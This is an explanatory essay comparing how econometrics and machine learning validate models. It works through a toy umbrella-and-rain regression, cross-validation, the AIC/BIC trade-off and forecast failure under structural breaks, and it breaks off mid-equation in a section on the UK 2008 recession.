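# Why econometrics and machine learning disagree about how to validate a model

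## Two ways of judging a model

Econometrics is the branch of economics that uses statistics to measure economic relations, such as the effect of a minimum wage on employment. Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn rules from data, usually to predict something, such as a house's sale price or whether a borrower will repay. People in both fields fit models to data, sometimes the same models, and then judge whether the result is good, a step they call validation. Econometricians mostly check whether a model describes the observed data soundly and isolates the relation they want to explain, while machine-learning researchers mostly check how well it predicts data not used to fit it.

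### One small regression

Suppose that somebody stands on the same street corner at eight every morning from Monday to Friday and counts how many of the first ten passers-by carry an umbrella. In the evening she reads the day's rainfall from a gauge. The week gets steadily wetter: the umbrella counts are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the rainfall is 1, 1, 4, 5 and 9 millimetres. (These are made-up numbers that keep the arithmetic easy.)

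The data-generating process is the real mechanism, chance included, that produces such numbers. Here it runs roughly as follows. Weather systems bring cloud, cloud brings rain, and the sight of cloud sends people back indoors for an umbrella. The observer has only her two columns of figures, and she writes down a model:

$$\text{rain} = a + b \times \text{umbrellas} + \text{error}$$

The model is misspecified, meaning that its form differs from that of the data-generating process, since cloud appears nowhere in it.

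Estimation means choosing values for *a* and *b*. The usual method, ordinary least squares, chooses the values that minimize the sum of squared gaps between actual and predicted rainfall. Here that gives *a* = 0 and *b* = 2, so the line predicts 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 mm. The remaining gaps, called residuals, are 1, −1, 0, −1 and 1. Their average square, the mean squared error, is 4/5 = 0.8. R-squared is the share of the variation in rainfall that the line accounts for. The squared deviations of rainfall from its average add up to 44 and the squared residuals add up to 4, so R-squared is 1 − 4/44, or about 91%. Both numbers measure in-sample fit, which is how closely a model matches the data used to estimate it.

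Even when R-squared is high, an econometrician wants residuals without any pattern, because a pattern is a sign that the model leaves out something systematic. The umbrella residuals are positive at both ends of the range and negative or zero in between, as they would be if rainfall rose along a curve and the observer had fitted a straight line to it. This pattern could easily be luck with only five days of data, but not with five hundred.

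Then there is identification, the conditions under which data can determine a causal effect or parameter. Let umbrellas have a true effect θ on rain, and cloud a true effect γ:

$$\text{rain} = \theta \times \text{umbrellas} + \gamma \times \text{cloud} + \text{noise}$$

If the noise is unrelated to umbrellas, a regression that leaves cloud out will settle, as the days pile up, on

$$b = \theta + \gamma \, \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{umbrellas}, \text{cloud})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{umbrellas})}$$

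Umbrellas do not cause rain, so θ is zero, and the value *b* converges to comes entirely from the other term. Data from a thousand more mornings would only estimate that wrong value more precisely. To correct it, the observer could measure cloud and add it to the model, or hand out umbrellas by lottery, which would make the covariance zero.

The same problem arises in more realistic settings. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, cites a regression of doctor visits on health insurance. If the model omits people's true state of health, the insurance coefficient mixes the effect of being insured with the effect of health, which also influences whether people take out insurance. Econometricians have written a large literature on detecting and correcting this problem, and much of what they mean by a sound model is that it is free of such bias.

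### Testing on other data

The weakness of in-sample fit as a standard is that anyone can improve it by making the model more flexible. A parabola fits the umbrella data better than a line, and a fourth-degree polynomial, which has five coefficients, passes exactly through all five points. Suppose we then observe 5 umbrellas on Saturday morning and 12 mm of rain by the evening.

| Model | Coefficients | In-sample mean squared error | R-squared | Prediction for Saturday | Squared error on Saturday |
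|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 0.80 | 91% | 10 mm | 4 |
| Parabola | 3 | 0.29 | 97% | 13 mm | 1 |
| Fourth-degree polynomial | 5 | 0 | 100% | 31 mm | 361 |

The model that fits perfectly gives an absurd forecast. Its five coefficients have captured the week's chance variation along with any real pattern, a fault known as overfitting. The error is larger than usual because Saturday's count lies outside the range of the other five. Saturday serves as a holdout sample, which is data set aside before estimation and used only to test the model. Accuracy on such data is called out-of-sample accuracy.

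Setting data aside is wasteful when the dataset is small. Cross-validation avoids this waste by splitting one dataset repeatedly, so that each part serves once as the holdout sample. With the umbrella data, one can drop Monday, fit the line to the other four days, predict Monday, and repeat this for each remaining day. The average squared error is 3.3, about four times the in-sample figure of 0.8. The same procedure gives 1.5 for the parabola, so cross-validation supports choosing the parabola over the line, as do the bowed residuals.

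Mullainathan and Spiess (2017) show how much this matters with real data. In *Machine Learning*, they predicted the log value of American homes from 150 characteristics, fitting each method to 10,000 homes and testing it on another 41,808. Ordinary least squares had an R-squared of 47.3% in the training sample and 41.7% in the holdout sample. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, fell from 85.1% to 45.5%. The forest looked almost twice as good as the regression in the training sample, but its R-squared in the holdout sample was only about four percentage points higher.

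Mullainathan and Spiess also used cross-validation, but to decide how complex each model should be. They split the training sample into eight parts, fitted the model to seven of them at each candidate setting (a tree depth of three, four, five and so on), predicted the eighth, and repeated this until each part had been predicted. They then refitted the model to the whole training sample, using the setting with the lowest average error, before testing it on the holdout homes. The holdout test was still needed because the chosen setting had the lowest error partly by luck, so its cross-validation error tends to understate its out-of-sample error, especially when many settings are tried.

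Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes economics and machine learning as following the same procedure. Each picks a set of permissible prediction rules, then searches it for the rule with the smallest average error on the data. Machine-learning researchers choose very large sets, while economists choose small ones, such as all the rules that follow from one theory of how people weigh risks, with a single number for risk aversion left to estimate. A search through a small set has little scope to fit chance patterns in the data, and Liang notes that out-of-sample testing is not strictly necessary for models with just a few parameters. It is indispensable for a neural network, because without it nobody can tell whether the network has learned a general pattern or memorised the data.

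This only partly excuses econometric habit. The risk of overfitting depends on the number of parameters relative to the data, so two coefficients are a lot for five mornings but very few for five thousand. It also depends on how many models the researcher tries. Someone who runs forty small regressions and publishes the best has in effect fitted a flexible model, and Oxford University Press's *Why economists should learn machine learning* accordingly treats specification searching in economics as a form of overfitting.

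When data are ordered in time, a random split can make a forecaster look more accurate than she is, because she may be using Thursday's data to predict Wednesday. A backtest avoids this by re-creating each past forecast using only data up to the date it would have been made. On Wednesday evening the observer fits her line to three days and, given Thursday's umbrella count, correctly predicts 5 mm for Thursday. On Thursday evening she refits it and predicts 6.5 mm for Friday, which is 2.5 mm too low. On Friday evening she predicts 10 mm for Saturday, which is 2 mm too low. Backtesting can also show that a model needs information nobody would have had at the time. Shmueli gives the example of a regression of today's airfares on today's oil price. It may explain airfares well, but it cannot forecast next month's because next month's oil price is also unknown.

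A simpler version of the backtest fits the model once, on the early years, and tests it on the later ones. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) recalled an example from the 1970s, when the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to predict Los Angeles ozone levels 12 hours ahead. The team had seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables. They fitted large regressions to the first five years and kept the last two for testing. The final model failed the test because it raised too many false alarms.

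### Describing, predicting, intervening

The three separate questions so far are whether the model describes these data, whether it will predict new cases that arise in the same way, and whether it will predict what happens if somebody intervenes.

The umbrella line fits its five days fairly well, apart from the curved pattern in the residuals. It would probably be somewhat useful next week too, because people will still check the sky before they leave the house. But suppose that during a drought the mayor gives an umbrella to everyone on the street. The umbrella count rises to ten, so the line predicts 20 mm of rain, even though the drought continues.

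No holdout test on the observer's records would have given warning of this. Every day in them, fitted or set aside, is a day on which people decided for themselves whether to carry an umbrella, and the mayor's scheme abolishes exactly that. As Liang puts it, error on a test set estimates the error to expect on new data from the same distribution. An intervention changes the distribution. (So do many things that nobody intends, such as a fashion for folding umbrellas that live in handbags all year.)

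Plenty of decisions need only a prediction, though. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare a person deciding whether to take an umbrella with a policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. Write *X* for the action, *Y* for rain and π for the payoff. The gain from a little more of the action is

$$\frac{d\pi}{dX} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X}(Y) + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X}$$

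The first term is the direct benefit of the action, which depends on how much rain there will be, so evaluating it requires a forecast. The second term is the benefit that comes from changing the rain, so evaluating it requires an estimate of the action's causal effect. An umbrella has no effect on rain, so ∂*Y*/∂*X* is zero and a forecast is enough. A rain dance can help only by changing the rain, so its value depends entirely on ∂*Y*/∂*X*. Most actual policies presumably have both kinds of benefit.

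Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of hip and knee replacement among older Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Patients take months to benefit from the operation, so it does little for those who die within the year. The researchers fitted a model with 3,305 variables to data on 65,395 patients and tested it on 32,695 others. About 4% of all patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. Of the tenth the model ranked as riskiest, 24% did. Doctors can use that ranking without knowing why these patients were likely to die.

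Causal questions arise even here. The study excluded deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them. It also examined whether the riskiest patients had the most to gain from a new joint, which would have weakened the case for operating on other patients instead. Indirect signs of need, such as earlier visits to the doctor for joint pain, did not vary significantly with predicted risk. That is reassuring, but it is a different kind of evidence from the holdout test.

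### The usual contrast, and a correction

In the best-known account of the disagreement, Breiman described two cultures among people who analyse data. Members of the data-modelling culture, which he estimated included 98% of statisticians, assume that a particular kind of random process generated the data, estimate its parameters, and validate the model by testing goodness of fit and examining the residuals. Members of the algorithmic culture treat the process as a black box, look for any function that predicts its output, and validate the model by its predictive accuracy. Breiman was writing about statisticians, but his description of the data-modelling culture also fits much of econometrics.

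Breiman complained that the majority's checks are weak. He simulated data with seven input variables and a controlled amount of curvature, and the standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. Many different models will therefore pass, and they can imply different explanations of what drives the outcome. This is a strong argument against relying on fit, but it gives only limited support to prediction as a guide to mechanisms, because Breiman found the same multiplicity among models with nearly equal error on a test set. He also observed that theorists of the algorithmic culture assume only that the data are independent draws from a single unknown distribution. This assumption puts few restrictions on the form of the process, but it is still very strong because it requires the process to stay the same.

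This account hardly mentions causation. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, Judea Pearl (2020) recalled his first impression that Breiman was trying to separate models that describe data from models of the process behind them, although the word "cause" did not appear.

Shmueli's central distinction is between explanatory modelling, which uses statistical models to test causal explanations, and predictive modelling, which uses a model or algorithm to predict new or future observations. (Her third category, descriptive modelling, summarises data compactly.) An explanatory modeller starts from a theory about concepts such as trust or health, finds measurable stand-ins for them, and wants the fitted equation to match the theory. A predictive modeller treats the equation as a tool and will use any variable that is available in time and improves the forecast.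 Explanatory modellers report R-squared and statistical significance, while predictive modellers report error on a holdout sample. Shmueli calls it a common misconception that holdout error can be inferred from R-squared and significance.

An economist testing a theory and a forecaster want different things from a coefficient. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a regression that estimates one coefficient at 1, give or take 0.001, and another at 4, give or take 10. The economist will value least squares because it is unbiased, meaning its estimates are right on average over many samples. The forecaster would do better to shrink the 4 towards zero, because in any one sample that estimate is mostly noise.

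According to Mullainathan and Spiess, machine learning revolves around predicting outcomes (ŷ), while many economic applications revolve around estimating parameters (β̂).

An estimated causal effect is also a prediction, so contrasting estimation with prediction is convenient but doesn't separate the two fields correctly. If a regression of rainfall on umbrellas gives a coefficient *b* of 2, reading *b* causally means predicting 2 mm of extra rain for every umbrella the mayor hands out. In a linear model, the best estimate of the coefficient is also the best guess of how much the outcome will change after a one-unit intervention. According to an Oxford University Press publication, estimating a treatment effect similarly requires a credible prediction of what would have happened to the same person without the treatment. Machine-learning researchers usually predict the outcome for a new case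 that arises without intervention, while econometricians often predict the change that follows when someone intervenes. The first kind of prediction can eventually be checked against the outcome, but the second is harder to check because nobody observes the same person both treated and untreated.

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that predictive accuracy should be the principal test of an economic model, so the predictive standard did not come to economics from computer science. *Predictive economics* (Pereira, 2025) revives his position in support of machine learning. The standard is attractive because, as Shmueli remarks, anyone can see whether a model predicts accurately, while an explanation can never be finally confirmed. Yet researchers who build explanatory models have seldom tested them this way. In two leading journals of information systems, a field whose members often train in economics,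 Shmueli and a colleague found 52 empirical papers with predictive claims among 1,072 published between 1990 and 2006. Only seven of the 52 included proper predictive modelling or testing.

The distinction between waiting for a case and acting on it can also disappear when a model is used. A bank that starts to lend by a model's scores changes who gets a loan, which changes the data later used to judge the model. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) argues that introducing a predictive system is a policy change and should be compared with how officials would have decided without it. Measuring the model's accuracy on old cases does not provide that comparison.

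## The argument that a model which describes the data well will predict well

Economic forecasters long relied on an argument that makes the econometric and the machine-learning standards agree. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, trace it to the econometrician Lawrence Klein, writing in 1971, and give it two premises:

1. The forecasting model is a good representation of the data-generating process.
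2. The structure of the economy will stay much the same over the period of the forecast.

The conclusion is that a forecaster should use the model that fits the past best and expect it to do about as well in the future. If that is right, an econometrician who has checked how well a model describes the data doesn't need to test its predictions separately.

Whether the argument applies depends on how strictly one reads its premises. *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy* (Hendry and Mizon, 1999) presents the standard theory in its strictest form, in which the forecaster knows the data-generating process, the process is constant, and the model coincides with it. No economic model meets those conditions. But Hendry and Mizon also use a short piece of regression algebra to show that the theory still holds fairly well when the forecaster's knowledge and the model are both imperfect,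 provided that the process stays constant.

### Why a wrong model can forecast as well as it fits

A stationary process is one whose averages, variances and correlations do not change over time. Suppose that *y* belongs to such a process and depends on two variables from the period before:

$$y_t = \theta + \beta_1 (z_{1,t-1} - \kappa_1) + \beta_2 (z_{2,t-1} - \kappa_2) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here κ₁ and κ₂ are the long-run averages of the two variables, θ is the average of *y*, and ε is noise. A forecaster who does not know about *z*₂ leaves it out. Her model is misspecified, but her forecasts are still right on average because the omitted term is a deviation from an average, which is zero on average. The omitted term makes individual forecasts worse, but it also made the fit worse in the same way, because it was already in the residuals when she estimated the model.

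Let both coefficients and all the variances equal 1, and ignore for now the error in estimating coefficients. The complete model has an error variance of 1. If the two variables are uncorrelated, the model without *z*₂ has an error variance of 2 in both the past and the future.

If *z*₁ and the missing variable have a correlation of 0.8, least squares gives *z*₁ a coefficient of 1.8, by the same formula that gave umbrellas a false effect on rain. An econometrician would say that this estimate is biased by 0.8. The bias helps a forecaster because the larger coefficient captures part of the missing variable's effect. Her error variance is 1.36, whereas it would be 2 if she used the true coefficient of 1.

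The result is only that a model will forecast no worse than its fit suggests. A model that fits poorly will still forecast poorly. Castle and colleagues use the term "forecast failure" only for forecasts that turn out significantly worse than expected, and they conclude that misspecification alone does not cause it in a stationary process, with some exceptions. A model with no intercept will give biased forecasts if the average of *y* is not zero. If the errors are correlated over time and the forecaster ignores this, she may calculate too narrow a margin of error and then see failures where there are none. Hendry and Mizon add that the result holds on average, excluding rare events.

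The advice to pick the best-fitting model still holds too. If one model encompasses another, meaning that it can account for the other's results, it has the smaller error variance in the sample. Hendry and Mizon argue that it therefore also has the smaller error variance in forecasts made under unchanged conditions.

So the first premise can be much weaker than it looks, but the second cannot be weakened, because even a model that matches the past process exactly will fail after a location shift. A location shift is a lasting change in the average level around which a variable moves.

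### Correcting the fit for flexibility

Real forecasters have to estimate their coefficients, which makes the fit look too good, as it did for the fourth-degree polynomial. Least squares has an exact correction for this.

Take 50 observations, a model of the right form with 10 estimated coefficients, and noise with variance 1. Write the outcomes as *y* = μ + ε, where μ is the systematic part. Least squares produces the fitted values *Hy*, where *H* is a matrix that projects the outcomes onto the patterns that the 10 input variables can form. Since μ is already such a pattern, *H* leaves it alone, and the residuals are

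$$y - Hy = \varepsilon - H\varepsilon$$

The expected sum of squares of the noise is 50, or 1 for each of the 50 observations. The projection has 10 dimensions, so it captures an expected 10 of the 50, whatever the variables are. The other 40 remains in the residuals, so the expected mean squared error on the fitted data is 40/50 = 0.8.

Now let nature produce 50 new outcomes at the same inputs, with the same systematic part and fresh noise ε̃. The forecast errors are

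$$(\mu + \tilde{\varepsilon}) - Hy = \tilde{\varepsilon} - H\varepsilon$$

The fresh noise contributes 50. The captured noise contributes another 10, because it is still in the fitted values but has nothing to do with the new outcomes. The expected error is 60/50 = 1.2. In general, with *n* observations, *p* coefficients and noise variance σ²,

$$\text{expected error on new outcomes} = \text{expected error on fitted data} + \frac{2\sigma^2 p}{n}$$

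and here the correction is 0.4. Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, puts the problem simply: the researcher has used the data twice, once to fit the model and once to check it.

Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, note that the correction is the same when the model is misspecified. Missing part of μ adds the same amount to the error on old and new outcomes, so the gap between the two errors does not change. A forecaster can therefore correct the fit of a wrong model without knowing how wrong it is.

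That convenience depends on the inputs staying the same, which is rare outside a designed experiment. Usually next week's umbrella counts differ from last week's. When the inputs are new draws from the same normal distribution and the model has the right form, the expected error rises by a further

$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n} \cdot \frac{p+1}{n-p-1}$$

or 0.06 in the example, which makes 1.26. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of coefficients.

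| Coefficients | Error on the fitted data | Error on new outcomes, same inputs | Error on new outcomes, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.04 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 5.44 |

Every model in the table has the right form, meaning that some setting of its coefficients reproduces the systematic part exactly. The one with 40 coefficients still fits best and predicts worst. The extra error on new inputs also depends on the sample drawn, and *Cross-validation* (2021) shows that it is smaller when the inputs in the estimation sample happen to be spread out in a way that pins down the coefficients precisely. If the model is misspecified, new inputs can add a bias that the formula leaves out. Cross-validation captures this bias because it tests each prediction at an input that the fit has not used.

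### Akaike's criterion and cross-validation

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a more general correction in 1973. The likelihood of a model is the probability, or probability density, that it assigns to the data actually observed, and the usual way to estimate the coefficients is to make this as large as possible. Akaike's rule is to choose the model with the highest value of

$$\log \text{likelihood} - \text{number of estimated parameters}$$

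For a regression with normal noise of known variance, the log likelihood is a constant minus the sum of squared residuals divided by 2σ². Subtracting *p*, multiplying by −2σ²/*n* and dropping the constant gives the mean squared error plus 2σ²*p*/*n*, or 0.8 + 0.4 in the example. Akaike's criterion therefore extends the correction just derived to any model that has a likelihood, including models of yes-or-no outcomes.

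Stone (1977), in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*, showed that in large samples the criterion makes the same choices as leave-one-out cross-validation, the procedure used earlier on the umbrella mornings. It does so without holding any data back, which makes it look like a tool of the econometric tradition. To score a model by cross-validation, Stone left out each observation in turn, estimated the model from the rest, and took the log of the density it gave to the one left out. The score is the sum of these logs.

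Removing an observation moves the estimates a little, always toward a worse fit to that observation. The total score is therefore lower than the ordinary log likelihood. The size of the gap depends on how strongly single observations pull on the estimates and how firmly the other data hold the estimates in place. If the model is true, these two quantities match, and the total loss is almost exactly one unit per parameter, which is Akaike's penalty.

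The derivation needs a large sample. For the five umbrella mornings, the formula raises the line's in-sample error from 0.8 to about 1.9 (taking the noise variance as 4/3, its usual estimate), whereas leave-one-out cross-validation gave 3.3. Monday and Friday cause most of the difference. They lie at the two ends of the range, so each pulls the line strongly towards itself, and a residual of 1 on either day grows to 2.5 when the observer refits the line without that day.

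Stone also assumes that the observations are a random sample from a single joint distribution and that the model is true. Cross-validation has an advantage on the second assumption, because it directly measures the loss from removing each observation and does not have to assume that the loss equals one unit per parameter. Under these conditions, an economist who ranks models by Akaike's criterion and a machine-learning researcher who ranks them by cross-validation will agree. The division between the two fields therefore cannot be explained simply by the fact that one holds data back and the other does not.

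### A version that needs no true model

Machine-learning theorists have their own version of the argument, without the first premise. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares choosing the rule with the lowest training error to choosing an archer by a single trial shot. In a large crowd of poor archers, somebody will probably hit the bullseye.

Suppose that somebody writes down *M* rules for predicting whether it will rain, before looking at any data, and then tests them all on *n* independent days. A rule's training error is the share of those days on which it was wrong. Its true error is the probability that it will be wrong on a new day. For a single rule, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the true error exceeds the training error by more than ε with a probability of at most

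$$e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

The probability that this happens to at least one of the *M* rules is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, which is *M* times as much. Set that equal to a small number δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule on the list satisfies

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This holds for every rule at once, so it holds for whichever one the researcher picks after seeing the results. With 1,000 rules, 1,000 days and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln 20,000 / 2,000), or about 0.07. If the best rule was wrong on 12% of the days, the researcher can be 95% confident that its true error is at most about 19%.

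The margin would be 0.04 for a single rule and 0.09 for a million, so a much longer list widens it surprisingly little. The margin is also cautious because, as Seldin notes, similar rules tend to do well by luck on the same data, so the number of rules overstates the danger.

None of the thousand rules has to describe how the weather works. Even a rule based on the price of onions would qualify if its training error were low. The bound requires that the rule have a low error on the observed data and come from a list that is not too long for the amount of data, whereas Klein requires that the model represent the process.

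A regression with coefficients that can take any value has an infinite list of rules, and so, in effect, does a neural network. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses a version of the bound that works for infinite lists. Each rule *h* gets a weight *P*(*h*) that does not depend on the data, and the weights add up to no more than 1. The term ln(1/*P*(*h*)) then replaces ln *M*. If the simplest rules get the largest weights, a simple rule has a small margin even when the list is infinite.

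A rule is simpler, in this sense, if it can be stored in a shorter computer file. The formula gives a margin of about 0.06 for a rule that compresses to 1,000 bits and was fitted to 100,000 cases, however many parameters the rule had before compression. Wilson reports that bounds of this kind give informative guarantees for models with billions of parameters, and argues that they also explain double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as models become more flexible. Counting parameters, as in the table above, is therefore a good measure of flexibility for ordinary least squares but a poor one for methods that favour simple solutions.

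### When the true model predicts worse

So far, models that describe the data well have also predicted well, once their fit has been corrected. But even when the process never changes, the model closest to the truth sometimes doesn't give the best forecasts.

Suppose that a variable affects the outcome with a coefficient of 0.1. The variable and the noise both have variance 1, the variable is uncorrelated with the others, and there are 50 observations. Omitting the variable adds 0.1² = 0.01 to a forecaster's expected squared error. Including it adds about 1/50 = 0.02, because she has to estimate its coefficient. She does better to leave it out, even if she is certain that it belongs in the model. The two errors are equal at about 100 observations, and with more than that the true model predicts better.

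Shmueli explains this by splitting expected prediction error into three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{estimation variance}$$

Explanatory modellers try to minimize bias, while predictive modellers minimize the sum of squared bias and variance, and so accept some bias in exchange for a larger reduction in variance. Castle and colleagues make the same point about forecasting models, where setting a small coefficient to zero is technically invalid but can improve the forecasts.

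The disagreement is minor when the coefficient is 0.1, but it becomes more serious when the variables are correlated. Suppose that the doubtful variable has a true coefficient of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.9 with another variable that stays in the model. Omitting it now adds only 0.3² × (1 − 0.9²), or 0.017, to the expected squared prediction error, because the other variable carries most of the same information. Including it still adds about 0.02, so the forecaster should drop it. But dropping it adds 0.27 to the coefficient of the remaining variable, so the better forecasting model would badly mislead an econometrician who wanted to know that variable's effect.

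### No rule is best at both

Researchers don't know the true coefficients, so they need a rule for deciding which variables to keep. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) subtracts one from a model's log likelihood for each parameter. The main alternative, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), subtracts half the natural logarithm of the number of observations for each parameter, which is about 2 for 50 observations and 6.9 for a million.

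BIC is consistent, meaning that if the true model is among a fixed set of candidates, the probability of choosing it approaches 100% as the sample grows. AIC is not consistent, and by Stone's calculation it still adds a given useless variable about 16% of the time, however large the sample. Song (2020), in *The AIC-BIC dilemma*, generated data from a cubic equation and used both criteria to choose among polynomials of degree one to five. Across 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 observations each, BIC selected the cubic 98.5% of the time and AIC 77.5%.

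AIC is minimax-rate optimal. A method's worst-case error is its prediction error, beyond the unavoidable noise, when the true coefficients take the values that suit the method worst. As the sample size *n* grows, AIC's worst-case error shrinks as fast as any method's can, in proportion to 1/*n* when the true model is among the candidates. Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no selection rule can combine this strength with BIC's. Averaging several models does not make the combination possible either, according to Yang (2008), in *Understanding the Literature on Model Selection and Model Combination*.

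The proof reduces to deciding whether to keep one variable. Suppose a rule keeps the variable if its estimated coefficient is more than *c* standard errors from zero. For AIC, *c* is always √2, about 1.4. A useless variable will sometimes pass any fixed threshold by chance, so for a rule to be consistent, *c* has to keep growing with the sample, as it does for BIC, where *c* is √(ln *n*).

Now suppose the true coefficient is *c*/2 standard errors. When *c* is large, the estimate will almost certainly fall below the threshold of *c* standard errors, and the rule will drop the variable. Dropping it adds (*c*/2)² times as much prediction error as estimating it would. Since *c* has no upper limit, neither does this ratio. AIC avoids this problem because its threshold is fixed, but for the same reason it never stops including useless variables.

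With a million observations, BIC keeps a coefficient only if its estimate is more than 3.7 standard errors from zero. It would omit a coefficient whose true value is 2.7 standard errors about 85% of the time. Each omission would add about seven times as much to the expected squared prediction error as estimating the coefficient would, but that is only about seven millionths of the noise variance.

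Casella and Consonni (2009), in *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction*, object that the theorem depends on extreme, even pathological, cases. The rule keeps performing badly only if the true coefficient shrinks as the sample grows, at just the speed that keeps it below the threshold. They show that a rule can have both properties if such cases are excluded. This seems right for a single coefficient that stays the same as the data accumulate. It is less reassuring when, as with much economic data, there is one sample of modest size and dozens of weak influences, because some of those coefficients will probably lie in the range where the rule performs badly.

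Others have tried to get around the theorem by changing what counts as good prediction. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) offers a method that is consistent and also performs well on prediction error added up over time. This does not contradict Yang, who measured the error at each sample size separately, and the paper conjectures that its method could not also meet Yang's standard. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) shows that the conflict also arises outside regression, proving a similar result for models that describe a population as a mixture of several groups.

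The best design for a holdout test also depends on which of the two aims a researcher has. Yang simulated a classification problem with two useful variables and one useless one, and used a holdout sample to choose between a classifier that used only the useful pair and one that used all three. With 100 observations, 30 for fitting and 70 for testing, the test picked the better classifier 83.5% of the time. Adding 800 observations and dividing them equally between fitting and testing reduced this to 77.2%, because with more data for fitting, the useless variable did less harm and the difference was harder to detect. When 90% of the 900 observations went into testing, the figure rose to 97.6%. The drop to 77.2% matters little to a researcher who only wants accurate classifications, because the two classifiers are almost equally good at that point.

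The "true model" in this literature need not be the causal model an econometrician might hope for. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) calls the search for the true model "identification", and defines that model as the smallest candidate that contains the function being estimated. That function describes the average outcome for given values of the observed variables. If the observer on the street corner has only her umbrella counts, umbrellas belong in the true model of rain, and BIC will select them.

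### Where the results need an unchanged process

All these results assume that the new data come from the same process as the old data, and in each case a specific step relies on that assumption.

Each of these results assumes that some feature of the old data carries over to the new data. The stationarity result assumes that the omitted term is zero on average. This was true in the past, but it stays true only if the omitted variable keeps its old average. The derivation of 0.8 and 1.2 assumes that the systematic part μ is the same in the new outcomes as in the old ones, so that it cancels out of the forecast errors. If a coefficient changes, μ no longer cancels completely, and no penalty for flexibility covers the remaining error. The comparison of 0.01 with 0.02 relies on the same cancellation. The figure of 1.26 also requires the new inputs to come from the old distribution.

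Stone uses each removed observation as a stand-in for a future one, which is legitimate if both come from the same distribution. In the bound for a list of rules, Hoeffding's inequality relates the training error to the expected error under the distribution that produced the training data. Calling this the "true error" on a new day assumes that the new day comes from the same distribution. The inequality also requires the days to be independent, which the stationarity result does not. Seldin discusses the same-distribution assumption in a chapter on limitations and pitfalls. Yang's theorem compares rules by their error in estimating one fixed regression function, so it also does not cover a function that changes after the choice is made.

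The forecaster who left out *z*₂ had an error variance of 1.36 with her coefficient of 1.8 on *z*₁, against 2 with the true coefficient of 1. Suppose an official now starts to set *z*₁ by decree, as the mayor did with umbrellas, so that its correlation with *z*₂ disappears while every average and variance stays the same. The error variance with the true coefficient is still 2, but with her coefficient it rises to 2.64. Akaike's criterion and cross-validation, applied to the data from before the decree, would both have selected 1.8.

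## British output in the 2008 recession: a sound model and a shifted average

Britain's output fell by about 6% in 2008 and 2009, at that time the largest fall since the Second World War. In February 2007 the Bank of England had forecast steady growth to the end of 2009, and a year later it expected only a slowdown. In *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, Hendry and Mizon (2012) reproduce both forecasts and ask what kind of modelling mistake could cause such large errors. They draw on a theory that Hendry and Michael Clements set out in two books in the late 1990s. The theory assumes that every model is a simplification, wrong in many ways, and that economies occasionally shift abruptly, whereas Klein had assumed a good model and a stable economy.

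### A shifted average and a changed slope

Take the earlier equation for *y*, with only one variable:

$$y_t = \theta + \beta (z_{t-1} - \kappa) + \varepsilon_t$$

As before, θ and κ are the averages of *y* and *z*, and *z* and the noise each have a variance of 1. A forecaster has somehow discovered this equation and the correct value of every parameter. Then, just as she starts to forecast, the average moves from θ to θ\*. Her forecast error becomes

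$$y_{T+1} - \hat{y}_{T+1} = (\theta^* - \theta) + \varepsilon_{T+1}$$

The average error is the new mean minus the old mean. It stays the same in every later period until she changes her value of θ.

If the slope changes to β\* instead, the error is

$$y_{T+1} - \hat{y}_{T+1} = (\beta^* - \beta)(z_T - \kappa) + \varepsilon_{T+1}$$

Like the omitted variable in the stationary case, the extra term is zero on average, so it only raises the error variance, from 1 to 1 + (β\* − β)². (Castle and colleagues say that the average error is still zero if κ moves as well, but that requires the forecaster to start measuring *z* from its new average.)

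Hendry and Mizon overstate their case when they conclude that every parameter can change without a noticeable effect as long as the average of *y* stays the same. The mean squared error rises from 1 to 5 whether θ falls by 2 or β goes from 1 to −1. After the location shift, the errors cluster around −2, so the forecaster can notice a run of misses on the same side and adjust for it. After the slope change, the errors fall on both sides of zero, and adding a constant to the forecasts does not help.

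It isn't always obvious from an equation which changes will move the average. Hendry and Mizon simulated a variable that depends on 0.8 times its own previous value, on a second variable and on noise. With an intercept of zero, halving the 0.8 to 0.4 for five periods barely affected the forecasts. With an intercept of 10, the same change made them fail badly, because it moved the long-run average from 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 to 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17. In another simulation, they gave the second variable an average of 10 and left it out of the forecasting model. They then halved the 0.8 and raised the intercept from 10 to 50 at the same time. The forecasts did not fail, because the two changes cancelled out and left the average at 100.

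### Five quarters of a small recession

Growth figures also depend on their own past. Let *x* be annual growth in per cent, measured each quarter, and let

$$x_t = \theta + \rho (x_{t-1} - \theta) + \varepsilon_t$$

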